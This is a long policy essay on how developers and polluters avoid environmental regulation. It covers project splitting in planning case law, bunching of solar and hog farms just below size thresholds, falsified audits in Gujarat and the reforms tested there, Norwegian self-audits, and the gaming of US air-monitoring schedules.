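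In *Raeshaw Farms Limited against Scottish Ministers* (2026), the Court of Session quashed permission for eight turbines in the Scottish Borders because the planning official had not properly considered whether the wind farm and its grid connection were one project. The official had reasoned that the connection would receive its own evaluation later and that nobody was trying to avoid an EIA. Neither reason was sufficient, because the developer's intention did not matter and, as the law firm TLT's *Infrastructure Planning Blog 39* adds, a later EIA for the connection was not certain. According to Pinsent Masons, Lady Wise said the official should have considered whether the wind farm and the connection were "so closely connected as to form parts of a single project".

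In both the bridge and the wind farm cases, officials counted benefits that depended on another part of the project. Tewkesbury's planning officer gave weight to the benefits of the new housing but told councillors to disregard its harms. The Scottish official credited the wind farm with benefits that required a grid connection. Lady Justice Andrews wrote of the bridge's benefits and harms that "you cannot have one without the other". An application that claims the benefits of a whole scheme but reports the harms of only one part is a useful warning sign, because an outsider can find the mismatch without knowing the developer's motives.

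### When building in phases is legitimate

Developers can reply that large schemes have to proceed in stages, because nobody can design every street of a new town before starting the first road, and the plans will change as people move in. The Court of Appeal accepted much of this. It found no evidence that Tewkesbury's council had split the scheme deliberately, and it thought there were sound reasons to start with the bridge: government funding was available only for a limited time, and work over a live railway takes a long time to prepare. It also cited an earlier ruling that an assessment can describe a project as evolving over several years.

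People who work with EIAs also recognise that splitting and ordinary phasing can look alike. *Examining 'Salami-Slicing' in Environmental Impact Assessment* (Ghirxi, 2023) draws on interviews with 10 people in Malta from the authority, environmental groups, practitioners, and developers and their lawyers. The interviews covered legitimate phasing as well as splitting, but the most prominent theme was what makes splitting possible, including developers' resistance to EIA, weak public participation and political influence. The sample is too small to establish how often either practice occurs.

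When a project is built in phases, an authority can still assess the whole scheme in outline at the start and examine each phase in detail when the plans are firmer. Tewkesbury's own consultants had modelled the traffic from the link road and the 826 homes, although the council presented the modelling only as background. At Fenwick Solar Farm near Doncaster, the developer did not know which of two grid connections the network operator would choose. TLT describes how the developer applied for both, and the minister gave consent for it to build only one.

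Some later works are too speculative to assess with the original project. Opponents of Sizewell C argued that its assessment should have covered two flood barriers that the operator might add if climate change turned out worse than anyone could reasonably foresee. The Court of Appeal allowed the government to postpone that assessment because nobody knew whether the station would ever need the barriers. The station can operate without them, unlike Tewkesbury's bridge, which was useless without a road across it.

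Postponing an environmental impact assessment carries a risk, because under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling a later assessment cannot cure an unlawful decision to do without one at the proper stage. The rule also has a practical reason, since a council that has already paid for a bridge will find it harder to refuse the houses that would justify it.

### Where the tests fail

The tests leave much to the authority's judgement. In *Wingfield* the High Court held that a judge can overturn an authority's view only if it is irrational or contains some other legal error. Lawrence concludes that such decisions are easy to explain but difficult to predict. Brodies calls the Tewkesbury bridge a rare example of a court agreeing that splitting had occurred. Such rulings could be rare even if splitting is common, as the Spanish study claims, because judges who defer to planning authorities will seldom find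 that it occurred.

FTB Chambers' *Splitting hairs* (2026) points out that deference also means two authorities could reach opposite conclusions about the same wind farm. Irish courts have instead treated the link between a wind farm and its grid connection as an issue of principle. That gives developers more certainty, but a general rule can also treat barely related works as one project.

A more serious weakness is that the authority may never consider whether two sites form one project. Under *Wingfield*, it has to do so only if it has information that raises the question, according to Landmark Chambers' *Dismissal of salami slicing style judicial review challenge to planning permission*. The tests therefore work best when the developer has published its plans, as Tewkesbury's council did for the housing, and offer little protection when a developer doesn't disclose a second phase.

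A developer who knows the factors can also make its projects look separate. It can put each site in a different company, leave a few years between applications, or enlarge a road so that it also serves someone else's land. Functional dependence is harder to disguise, since a power plant that needs its neighbour's gas will need it no matter who owns the pipe. But the three blocks of forest in the earlier example do not depend on one another, so an authority could judge them only by ownership, timing and proximity.

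*Criteria for Identifying Splitting of Projects (Salami-Slicing) Tactic* (Pouikli and Tsakalogianni, 2022) suggests using such criteria as rebuttable presumptions. Under this kind of rule, officials might presume that two neighbouring sites with the same owner were one project unless the developer proved otherwise. This would help when officials lack information, because the developer knows what it plans to build next. Officials would still have to find out that the sites had the same owner.

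### Adding up the effects of separate projects

Cumulative assessment avoids many of these difficulties because it applies regardless of who owns the projects or whether anyone planned them together. When English planning authorities screen a project, they must already consider how its effects would combine with those of existing or approved developments. Lawrence notes that this is generally narrower than assessing two developments as one project.

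Considering projects together is also least effective at the start of a series. An official who screens the first 60-hectare block of forest has no earlier blocks to count. Officials can consider 120 hectares when they screen the second block and 180 when they screen the third, but by then the first has been planted. If the blocks belong to different farmers, the last to apply may have to pay for an assessment that the first avoided, even though all three forests do equal damage.

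Authorities can also leave a future project out of an assessment because they know too little about it. Brodies describes a challenge to the government's approval of two offshore wind farms. The court held that the government could approve them without assessing the cumulative effects of a future substation extension, because plans for the extension were too preliminary to provide reliable information.

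The choice of comparison can make even a combined effect look small. In another case that Brodies reports, a campaigner argued that the government should have added up the carbon emissions of three road schemes before comparing them with the national carbon budget. The court accepted that comparing each scheme separately was logical, partly because scientific guidance advised against combining them. There is a good argument for this, since carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever a car emits it, and grouping roads by district would be arbitrary. But almost any single road's emissions are negligible compared with a national total. Ireland made a similar argument about the Burren, where the surveyed sites covered less than 1% of some 30,000 hectares.

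Strategic assessment is meant to address the problem earlier, by examining the plan that gives rise to the projects. García-Ureta observes in *Environmental Impact Assessment in the EU* that plans largely determine where projects go and what they look like. Yet the EU did not require assessments of plans until 2001, 16 years after it required them for projects. Strategic assessment can prevent splitting only if developers wait for the plan. Tewkesbury's council sought permission for its bridge before it had adopted any plan for the housing, because the grant would have expired if it had waited.

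## Solar farms and hog farms built just below a threshold

A developer can also stay below a threshold by building a smaller project. This is usually legal, and it leaves better evidence than splitting a project does, because the resulting bunching just below the threshold shows up in public records. Economists use this bunching to measure how strongly a rule affects what developers build.

### Why a single number causes bunching

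Suppose a solar developer earns £40,000 for every megawatt (MW) of capacity, and any farm above 50 MW needs a special permit that costs £1 million. (Both sums are illustrative.) A 50 MW farm earns £2 million. A 60 MW farm earns £2.4 million, but only £1.4 million after the permit, so the developer earns more by building 50 MW. A farm has to reach 75 MW before the extra capacity earns enough to pay for the permit. A developer whose site could hold 60 MW will therefore build 50, while one whose site could hold 120 MW will buy the permit and use the whole site.

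More generally, let T be the threshold, C the extra cost of the higher tier and g the earnings from each additional unit of size. No developer gains by building between T and T + C/g. *Effects of Clean Water Act Regulations on Firm-Level Decisions in Agriculture* (Sneeringer and Key, 2010), a preliminary draft by two economists at the US Department of Agriculture, calls this range the "unprofitable zone". It exists because developers incur the whole extra cost as soon as they cross the threshold. If the permit instead cost £20,000 for each megawatt above 50, every extra megawatt would still earn a profit and developers would have no reason to stop at the threshold.

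To measure bunching, researchers first estimate how many projects of each size there would have been without the rule. They can fit a smooth curve to the sizes well away from the threshold and extend it across the middle, or they can use the distribution from before the rule existed. Then they compare the excess below the threshold with the gap above it, as in this invented example:

| Capacity | Farms expected without the rule | Farms built |
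|---|---|---|
| 30–40 MW | 60 | 60 |
| 40–50 MW | 50 | 114 |
| 50–60 MW | 42 | 6 |
| 60–70 MW | 35 | 15 |
| 70–80 MW | 29 | 21 |
| 80–90 MW | 24 | 24 |

Developers built 64 more solar farms between 40 and 50 MW than the curve predicts, and 64 fewer between 50 and 80 MW. Some developers still built in the higher range because their profits or permit costs differed from the average. The curve predicts 106 farms in that range, so about 60% of them were kept below the 50 MW threshold. The percentage depends on the comparison group, so if the curve predicts 200 farms of all sizes above 50 MW, the same 64 farms are 32% of the total.

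The gap above the threshold matters as much as the peak below it, because a peak can form without any rule. If grid operators offered connections in blocks of 50 MW, farms would cluster at 50 MW, but some of them would probably have been scaled up from smaller sizes rather than down from larger ones. The gap can also be larger than the peak, because some developers will abandon a project instead of shrinking it.

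*Size-Based Environmental Regulation* (Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker, 2025) applies this kind of analysis to 46,348 industrial facilities in nine American states. Under the Clean Air Act, a plant that could emit at least 100 tons of a pollutant a year generally counts as a "major source" and faces stricter standards, more frequent permit renewals and closer enforcement. The paper's preliminary results show substantial bunching below the threshold. It estimates that the unprofitable zone runs from 100 to about 124 tons.

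### English solar farms at 49.9 megawatts

The Planning Act 2008 made every solar farm above 50 MW in England a nationally significant infrastructure project, so the developer had to apply to central government, and a minister decided after a long public examination. Local councils decided on smaller farms. Frankham X Alpaca Communications' *6 months on* (2026), a briefing by two consultancies, puts the usual cost of national consent for a farm just above 50 MW at £750,000 to £2 million, and the usual time at three to four and a half years. A council that approves a farm at the first attempt takes 12 to 18 months. Its fee for a farm of that size is about £183,000, although the developer must also pay to prepare the application.

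Solar Energy UK, a trade association, counted 174 solar farms built or planned at 49.9 MW and found that nobody had proposed one between 50 and 99.9 MW (*Solar industry welcomes English planning reforms*, 2024). The association had an interest in this finding because it wanted a higher threshold, but an analyst at the property firm Savills, writing for IPE Real Assets, found a similar gap. Of 1,844 ground-mounted solar projects that had won permission or were awaiting a decision between 2010 and 2024, only 12 exceeded 50 MW, and the smallest of those was 138 MW.

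Readers can see the effect of the threshold in these figures without fitting a curve, but they cannot tell how large the farms would otherwise have been. Some of the 174 might have reached 55 MW and others 90, and a few would have stopped near 50 anyway for lack of land or grid capacity. Frankham X Alpaca Communications give the example of a developer whose network operator offers a 75 MW connection. Under the old threshold, the developer would either build 50 MW and leave a third of the connection unused or pay for the national process.

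The government accepted that the threshold was distorting the market. In the debate recorded in Hansard's *Infrastructure Planning (Onshore Wind and Solar Generation) Order 2025* (2025), the energy minister Lord Hunt said that developers were artificially capping their projects just below 50 MW, which could waste sites and grid connections. Lord Teverson, another peer, had asked the owners of every solar farm visited in recent years what its capacity was, and all had answered 49.5 MW.

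The number had also aged. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Infrastructure* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, explains that modern panels need less land per megawatt than older ones. A threshold fixed in 2008 therefore caught physically smaller farms as panels improved, although nobody had decided that smaller farms needed national scrutiny. (Rules that sort AI models by the amount of computation in their training have a similar problem.)

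The 50 MW threshold determined who would approve a solar farm. Separate regulations govern whether a farm needs an environmental impact assessment, as the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Solar Power* (2026) confirms. Newark and Sherwood District Council's *LPA Screening Response report* shows how they apply to a 49.9 MW farm on about 93 hectares of farmland. The farm was far above the relevant threshold of half a hectare, so the council had to consider whether significant environmental effects were likely, even though staying at 49.9 MW had let the developer avoid a minister's decision. The 174 farms are therefore strong evidence that developers will resize a project to avoid a costly procedure, but not that these developers avoided environmental assessment.

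### After the threshold moved to 100 megawatts

The government first proposed a threshold of 150 MW but chose 100 after consulting the industry and the public. The new threshold took effect on 31 December 2025, according to *Solar NSIP threshold raised to 100MW* (2026), a note by the law firm Mills & Reeve. None of the 12 large projects in the Savills count would have moved to a local council at 100 MW, but at least the smallest would have at 150 MW.

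Before the change, the surveyor Jonathan Stott predicted in the trade publication Solar Power Portal that developers would shrink some projects to fit below the new threshold, and he was watching for an influx of applications at 99.9 MW. Early evidence fits his prediction. Six months after the change, Frankham X Alpaca Communications listed seven projects using or planning to use the council route. Two were 98 MW, two were 99.9 MW and one was exactly 100 MW, which still qualifies because only farms above 100 MW need national consent. The other two, at 55 and 60 MW, were in the range developers had previously avoided.

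So the old gap has begun to fill, and a new cluster may be forming at the top of the local range. Seven projects are too few to confirm this, and the consultancies chose them as early examples rather than counting every project. Large projects may also have come first because their developers had been waiting for the rule to change. TotalEnergies' *North Ray Solar Farm*, the developer's page on one of the 98 MW projects, gives the new threshold as the reason for applying to the council, but that doesn't explain why the developer chose that size. The government's impact assessment includes plans to check for clustering below 100 MW, which should eventually provide better evidence.

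Raising the threshold also moved decisions to councils that may not be ready for them. In *The Infrastructure Planning (Onshore Wind and Solar Generating Stations) Order 2025* (2025), the Regulatory Policy Committee accepted the case for the change but wanted the government to clarify whether councils had the staff and expertise. In pv magazine's *UK planning reform targets solar development dead zone* (2024), the planning lawyer Gareth Phillips warned that many councils already found it politically difficult to approve farms of about 49 MW and might struggle with farms twice the size. In March 2026 the local authority decided that a 99.9 MW scheme at Burton Lazars in Leicestershire did not need an environmental impact assessment. National policy assumes 1.6 to 2.25 hectares per megawatt, so a farm of that capacity would normally cover 160 to 225 hectares.

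### Hog farms just under 2,500 animals

American hog farms produce large amounts of manure, which can leak from storage or wash off fields into rivers. Rules from the 1970s required a large farm to have a permit only if it had already discharged waste into a waterway. A farm that expected to discharge only in a major storm did not need one, so in practice its owner often decided whether the rules applied. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that this had failed to prevent pollution. In 2003 it required every farm with 2,500 or more hogs weighing at least 55 pounds to apply for a permit, regardless of the owner's judgement.

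The farm also had to spread its manure at a rate that the soil and crops could absorb, which might mean renting more land or paying to haul manure away. This duty covered the manure from all the hogs on the farm, not just from the 2,500th onwards, so crossing the threshold by one animal could create a large new cost.

In *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations*, Sneeringer and Key (2011) tested whether farmers avoided that cost. They compared farms that raise hogs to market weight in the national farm censuses of 2002, before the new rules, and 2007, after them. The threshold was 2,500 head in both years, so a change in the pattern around it would point to the stricter duties as the cause. Sneeringer and Key (2012) report in *Stricter Rules Prompt Livestock Producers To Choose Farm Size*, a summary of the results, that the distribution of farm sizes was smooth through 2,500 head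 in 2002 but broke sharply there by 2007. They estimate that 8% of potentially regulated farms near the threshold avoided the rules by staying just below it, and up to 23% did so in some states.

The bunching came mainly from new farms built just below the threshold. Their owners could choose a size before building, whereas an established farmer would have had to leave expensive barns partly empty. An inspector who looked only for farms that had shrunk would have missed most of the avoidance.

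Hog farmers responded much less than English solar developers did, possibly because a larger farm has lower costs per animal, which makes staying small more costly. Uneven enforcement between states may also have contributed, since a farmer who expects no inspection has no reason to stay below 2,500. Michigan, for example, relied on farmers to follow good practice voluntarily and adopted a permit programme only in 2002. A regulator that finds no bunching therefore cannot assume that its rule is cheap to follow, because developers may be ignoring it.

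The rules still reduced some pollution. In *Size-based regulation and water quality*, Chen, Lade and colleagues (2025) matched regulatory records for livestock farms in Iowa with readings from water monitors downstream. After the 2003 rules, ammonia concentrations below large hog farms fell by 6 to 8 percentage points. The reductions were largest in months of heavy rain, when manure is most likely to wash off fields, which suggests that the rules caused them. Phosphorus and dissolved oxygen levels improved little or not at all.

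These results show that a threshold can work on the farms above it even if others avoid it. But Chen and colleagues estimate that the new rules had little discernible effect on Iowa's overall water quality, because pollution rose downstream of mid-sized hog farms, which were exempt and had become more numerous relative to large ones. A study that measured only the regulated farms would have made the policy look like a success. Avoidance may have contributed to the shift toward mid-sized farms, since Sneeringer and Key's draft names Iowa among the states with the strongest evidence of it, but the shift could also have had other causes.

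### Smaller projects and false figures

A farmer who keeps 2,499 hogs to stay just below the threshold obeys the law, and Sneeringer and Key's draft describes such avoidance as a form of compliance. A farmer who keeps 2,800 but reports 2,499 breaks the law and under-classifies the farm. Both farms appear at the same point on a chart of reported sizes.

A researcher needs a second source of information about size to tell them apart. False reporting is less likely in the hog study because it uses confidential census returns instead of permit applications, which gave farmers less to gain by lying. A solar farm's capacity is hard to falsify because an engineer can read the ratings on the equipment.

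Ozaltun and colleagues had a harder task, because the Clean Air Act threshold applies to what a plant could emit, which consultants calculate from its design. They looked at the ratio of actual to potential emissions, which should be unusually high just below the threshold if plants there had understated their potential. The ratio averaged about a fifth on both sides of the threshold, so widespread and gross understatement seems unlikely, although an average could hide a few dishonest plants.

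A developer can also exploit the choice of measure without lying. Solar panels produce direct current, which inverters convert to alternating current for the grid. Pinsent Masons report that it was once unclear which of the two counted towards the 50 MW threshold. The government settled on the inverters' combined alternating-current capacity, so a developer can add panels and cover more land without changing the farm's official capacity.

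Actually building smaller projects to stay below a threshold may reduce the harm from each one without reducing the total. If the country needs a fixed amount of solar power, smaller farms mean more sites and more grid connections. Similarly, if two hog farms with 2,400 animals each replace one with 4,800, they produce as much manure but avoid the stricter duties.

### Raising, smoothing and combining thresholds

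A regulator who discovers bunching can raise the threshold, as the British government did. This is reasonable when the old threshold covers projects that do too little harm to justify the cost. But a higher threshold creates a new unprofitable range above it unless the extra cost also falls. In the earlier example, raising the threshold for the £1 million permit from 50 MW to 100 MW would remove the gap between 50 and 75 MW but create one between 100 and 125 MW. It would also exempt every farm between 50 and 100 MW from the stricter process, including any that needed it.

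Introducing the duties in smaller steps addresses the cause of bunching more directly. Suppose the regulator divides the £1 million into five charges of £200,000, payable when a farm passes 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 MW. A developer at 50 MW can then recover the first charge by adding only 5 MW, so the unprofitable zone there shrinks from 25 MW to 5 MW. The other four steps create similar zones, but crossing any one of them costs a developer much less than crossing the original threshold did.

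*Environmental regulation and firm size* provides the best evidence on graduated tiers. It uses applications to set up polluting businesses in five Indian states to examine a reform that reduced the regulatory burden on some industries. Smaller firms entered industries where the burden fell from high to intermediate, but the reform had no effect where it fell from intermediate to low. Firms may ignore small differences between tiers, or most of the burden may have been in the top tier.

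Graduating requirements by tier has limits. A fee or an inspection schedule can rise gradually, but a public hearing either takes place or does not. Each additional tier also adds a boundary that developers can misjudge and officials must police. *Does Size Matter?*, an economic analysis of exemptions for small businesses, finds that lighter rules for small firms can be efficient because some compliance costs are the same for a firm of any size. The result is less clear once the analysis includes the cost of administering the exemptions.

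A regulator can also combine size with other criteria. A headcount ignores where the manure goes, so a farm with 2,000 hogs beside a river may do more damage than one with 3,000 on a dry plain. A rule could cover any farm that has at least 2,500 hogs or is close to water. If the stricter duties applied only to farms that met both conditions, an owner could escape them by staying under 2,500 hogs or by building away from water, so the rule would be easier to avoid than a headcount alone.

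Regulators must also decide which capacity to count together toward a threshold. TLT's *Infrastructure planning blog an energy round up* pointed out that the draft of the order raising the solar threshold did not make clear whether wind and solar capacity on the same site counted together. A site with 60 MW of each would be above a combined threshold of 100 MW but below separate 100 MW thresholds for wind and solar.

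Another option is to keep the threshold but let officials apply the stricter process to some projects below it, as some countries do in environmental screening. Section 35 of the Planning Act 2008, for example, allows ministers to direct a solar farm below the threshold into the national process. This makes it less attractive to build just below the threshold. In the original example, if officials demanded the £1 million permit from 40% of the farms that stop at 50 MW, stopping there would save £600,000 on average instead of £1 million, and the unprofitable zone would shrink from 25 MW to 15 MW. The power works only if officials choose the right projects, which Trentino's officials may not have done with quarries, and use it often enough for developers to take it seriously. It also makes planning harder for the developer of a harmless 40 MW farm, who has to raise money before knowing which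 process will apply.

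## The Gujarat experiment on who picks and pays the auditor

The English solar farms that clustered just below 50 MW really were that size. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors reported a similar cluster of industrial plants polluting just under the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues sent a second team to remeasure the plants' pollution and found that many of the reported readings were false (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

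The Gujarat auditors measured compliance with pollution limits and did not choose a risk tier. But the regulator had the same problem as an official who screens a project, because its information came from someone with a reason to please the developer.

### Auditors who depended on the plants

Gujarat's High Court introduced environmental audits in 1996, after government inspections appeared to have failed to enforce pollution standards. Under the scheme, a plant with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons. The auditor measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, then sent a report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

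The court saw the conflict of interest and tried to limit it. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, its teams had to be recertified every two years, and the regulator could disqualify a firm that filed false reports. But plants still chose their auditors and negotiated the fee, so a firm with a reputation for leniency could expect more business. It could also charge less, because if it had already agreed on the result, it did not need to pay a laboratory.

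Audit prices suggest that many auditors skipped at least some of the measurements. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in their study, would cost about 40,000 rupees. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and hardly reviewed them. Industry then asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the regulator was ignoring them, but the court refused.

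The audited party hired its own auditor in every market that Duflo and colleagues knew of. Proposals for auditing AI developers have to deal with the same conflict of interest.

### Four changes for 233 plants

The researchers and the regulator ran a randomised trial in 2009 and 2010. It covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A lottery put 233 of them under a new audit system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

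- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. A back-check is a second, independent measurement of something an auditor has already reported. The colleges arrived unannounced, typically 10 days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
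- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system. The researchers had not told auditors this might happen, and they kept the results from the regulator. The back-checks let them compare auditors' reports with the colleges' findings under both systems.

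### Invented readings just below the limit

The limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in chimney gases, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met it, and that 73% had readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

The cluster could have formed without any auditor lying. Plants might have spent just enough on pollution control to stay legal, or the regulator might have set the limit where most plants already were. But in either case the back-checks would have found the same cluster, and they did not.

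They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Taking a reading costs money, and an auditor could avoid that expense by writing down a number just under the limit, which attracted no attention. The old audits therefore didn't show which plants were cleanest or dirtiest, so a regulator could not have used them to find the dirtiest plants and inspect those first.

The table compares the two systems. The figures for all pollutants are calculated from the regression estimates that Duflo and colleagues report.

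| Share of readings | Old system: auditors | Old system: back-checks | New system: auditors | New system: back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particulates at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
| All pollutants, at or below the limit | 84.5% | 55.7% | 66.9% | 61.5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the back-checks did. The new system cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Auditors concealed about 65% of the readings above the limit under the old system (28.8 of 44.3 points) and about 14% under the new one. These false negative rates are approximate, because any compliant reading wrongly reported as a violation would offset a concealed one. Auditors clearly still falsified some readings under the new system, since they reported far too many particulate readings just below the limit.

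Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new system, so the reform probably did not work by attracting more honest auditors. A less precise comparison using the back-checks suggests the same.

The reform did not reach plants that filed no audit. Roughly 30% of each group failed to file in a given year, although the regulator could close a plant for this. Some had shut down or changed products, but the most common excuse was that the plant was not eligible. Eligibility depended on what a plant made, where its wastewater went and how much it discharged. A dye manufacturer discharging less than 25,000 litres a day was generally exempt. Plants were therefore classifying themselves when they decided whether the audit rules applied, and the trial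 did not change this. Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old system, the plants that did not file included especially dirty ones.

### A smaller effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had filed no report. They combined different pollutants by expressing readings in standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the economists' research network, J-PAL, gives the overall reduction as 28%, but the journal article reports it only in standard deviations.

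The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Pollution can fall a lot and still exceed the limit if it starts far above it. For example, at plants whose wastewater received no further treatment, biochemical oxygen demand (the amount of oxygen that waste uses up as it decays) averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30. A fall of 0.30 standard deviations would lower that average to about 130, still more than four times the limit.

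The dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts, probably because the regulator was much more likely to punish them severely. It threatened closure or disconnected a plant's utilities in under 10% of cases when its inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when they found pollution above 10 times the limit. An honest audit therefore put a plant at serious risk of these penalties only if its readings were very high.

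The average reduction in pollution also depends on a few extreme plants. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations. The evidence that the reform made auditors more truthful is much stronger than the evidence that it made plants cleaner.

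### Which of the four changes mattered

The trial cannot show how much each change contributed, because every plant under the new system received all of them. The sample was too small to test the changes separately. Duflo and colleagues also argue that some of the changes would have little effect alone. If plants still chose their auditors, a back-checked auditor would have to weigh the risk of exposure against the loss of future clients. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could take the higher fee, skip the sampling and perhaps accept a payment from the plant as well.

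The bonus for accuracy started a year after the other changes, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling through the first year, presumably because the plants were getting cleaner. When the bonus began, reported pollution at these plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump at plants under the old system. Most likely, some auditors had still been understating pollution and stopped once accuracy affected their pay.

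The evidence on the bonus is not experimental, because the researchers introduced it for all the auditors in the new system at the same time. They also showed each auditor how the accuracy formula scored that auditor's first-year readings. Learning that their accuracy was being measured might have improved the auditors' readings even without the bonus.

The evidence that back-checks helped is weaker. Auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system after a recent back-check of one of their clients, perhaps because they realised any plant could be checked. The higher fee alone probably made little difference, since audit firms that worked under both systems earned the extra income but still reported less truthfully at plants under the old one.

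### Gujarat after the trial

The regulator approved a permanent version of the scheme in 2012 but did not put it into effect until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a non-profit that helped fund the trial. Since March 2015, software has assigned auditors at random across the state, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can influence the match. J-PAL reports that plants pay a fixed fee for the audit, so industry again funds the audits, but auditors no longer depend on plants to choose them. Academic auditors recheck the work. 3ie's list of the changes Gujarat adopted does not include the accuracy bonus.

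The blogger gulzar05 (2015) questioned whether anyone needed a long and expensive trial to learn that independent auditors are more truthful than auditors whom the plants choose and pay. The criticism is fair about the direction of the result but not about its size. gulzar05 also conceded that the trial had helped reformers overcome resistance inside the regulator. The old audits had continued for more than a decade even though everyone involved knew they were unreliable.

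Neither 3ie nor J-PAL reports whether audits stayed accurate once the scheme covered the whole state. Duflo and colleagues warned that results might fade over a longer period, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

India's national government has since adopted part of the design. Its Environment Audit Rules, which the environment ministry issued in August 2025, assign auditors at random and bar those with financial or family ties to the project, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules leave payment to later guidelines and do not mention the conflict of interest that payment can create. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal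 commentary, adds that unclear lines of authority and limited transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

### More inspections in Gujarat and Norway

A regulator could instead leave the auditors alone and send out more of its own inspectors. The Gujarat team tested this in a parallel trial that raised the number of government inspections from about two a year to four. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report to 3ie, gives preliminary results. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers suggest that an inspection was still several steps away from any penalty.

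Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, reports a similar result from Norway and a direct test of self-assessment. The Norwegian environmental regulator had just begun to monitor 1,975 firms that imported goods that might contain hazardous substances, such as toys and electronics. Between 2008 and 2010 it carried out 534 audits, choosing at random which firms to audit and how. In 114 audits, an official visited the firm and filled in a form about its products and practices. In the other 420, the firm filled in the same form itself and posted it back.

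Officials found at least one violation in 54% of the site visits but in only 30% of the self-audits. Since the regulator had assigned the two types at random, the firms should have had similar numbers of violations. If the visits caught every violator, the self-audits missed about 44% of them. (Telle's text says that self-audits detected violations in "80 percent fewer" firms, which does not fit these figures.)

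Firms that audited themselves supplied the facts, but an official read every form and decided whether it showed a violation. European developers have the same role in environmental screening. The Norwegian result suggests that an official's judgement offers limited protection when the facts come from the firm. It does not show that the firms lied. Telle calls the reporting evasive but acknowledges that some firms may not have understood the rules, and that visits and forms may have picked up different kinds of violation.

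Before the audits began, the regulator also sent a random selection of firms a letter warning that audits would become much more frequent. Later audits found violations at more of the firms that received the letter (41%) than of those that did not (33%), though the difference could be due to chance. An actual audit had a much clearer effect. Firms the regulator had audited the year before had a violation rate of 26%, compared with 41% for the rest. The improvement was greater after a site visit than after a self-audit.

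Telle thinks the letter may have failed because the regulator usually gave violators a warning and a chance to correct the problem before penalizing them. In the notation used earlier, this makes the penalty F zero for a first detection. The condition for under-classification, p(C + F) < C, then becomes pC < C, which is true whenever the chance of detection p is below 100%. A firm that expects a warning first loses nothing by waiting for an inspection, even if inspections are frequent. Other explanations are possible, including that firms did not read the letter or did not believe it.

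### Cleaner air on monitoring days in the United States

Even an accurate measurement can be misleading if the polluter knows when it will take place. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance under both systems, so a plant could run its filters on the day and switch them off afterwards. The American system for monitoring fine particles in outdoor air was similarly predictable, because many sites operated only one day in six and the EPA published the dates for the whole year. A site on this schedule cost about $21,000 a year, roughly half as much as one that operated daily.

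The readings help determine which of two legal categories a county falls into. If its air fails the national standard, factories there face stricter permits, more inspections and larger fines, and the local government can lose federal highway money. A county whose air is clean only on monitoring days may therefore wrongly end up in the less strict category.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 sites where monitors ran one day in six. Particle pollution was, on average, 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when the county's readings in the previous month had been above the legal annual standard, and it disappeared when recent air quality had been good.

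No natural cycle matches the EPA's six-day calendar, so the schedule itself is the likely cause. Zou also found evidence that supports this. There was no gap around sites that monitored every day, and the gap disappeared at 490 sites after they closed.

Local governments, as well as factories, may have gamed the monitoring schedule. Many American cities issue warnings on days when they expect bad air, asking residents to drive less and save energy. Zou found that cities were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitoring day. The increase amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, but factories cannot issue public warnings, so it is evidence of gaming by officials.

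The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) later looked for the same pattern in data from 2014 to 2020. It found that fine-particle pollution was about 9% higher on off days at sites that operated one day in three, and about 4% higher at daily sites when they were offline. Its analysis of one-in-six sites was inconclusive. Zou, by contrast, had found a clear gap at one-in-six sites and almost none at one-in-three sites. The two studies covered different periods and used different data. The inspector general's pollution estimates drew partly on ground monitors, which might make them less reliable on days when a monitor was off.

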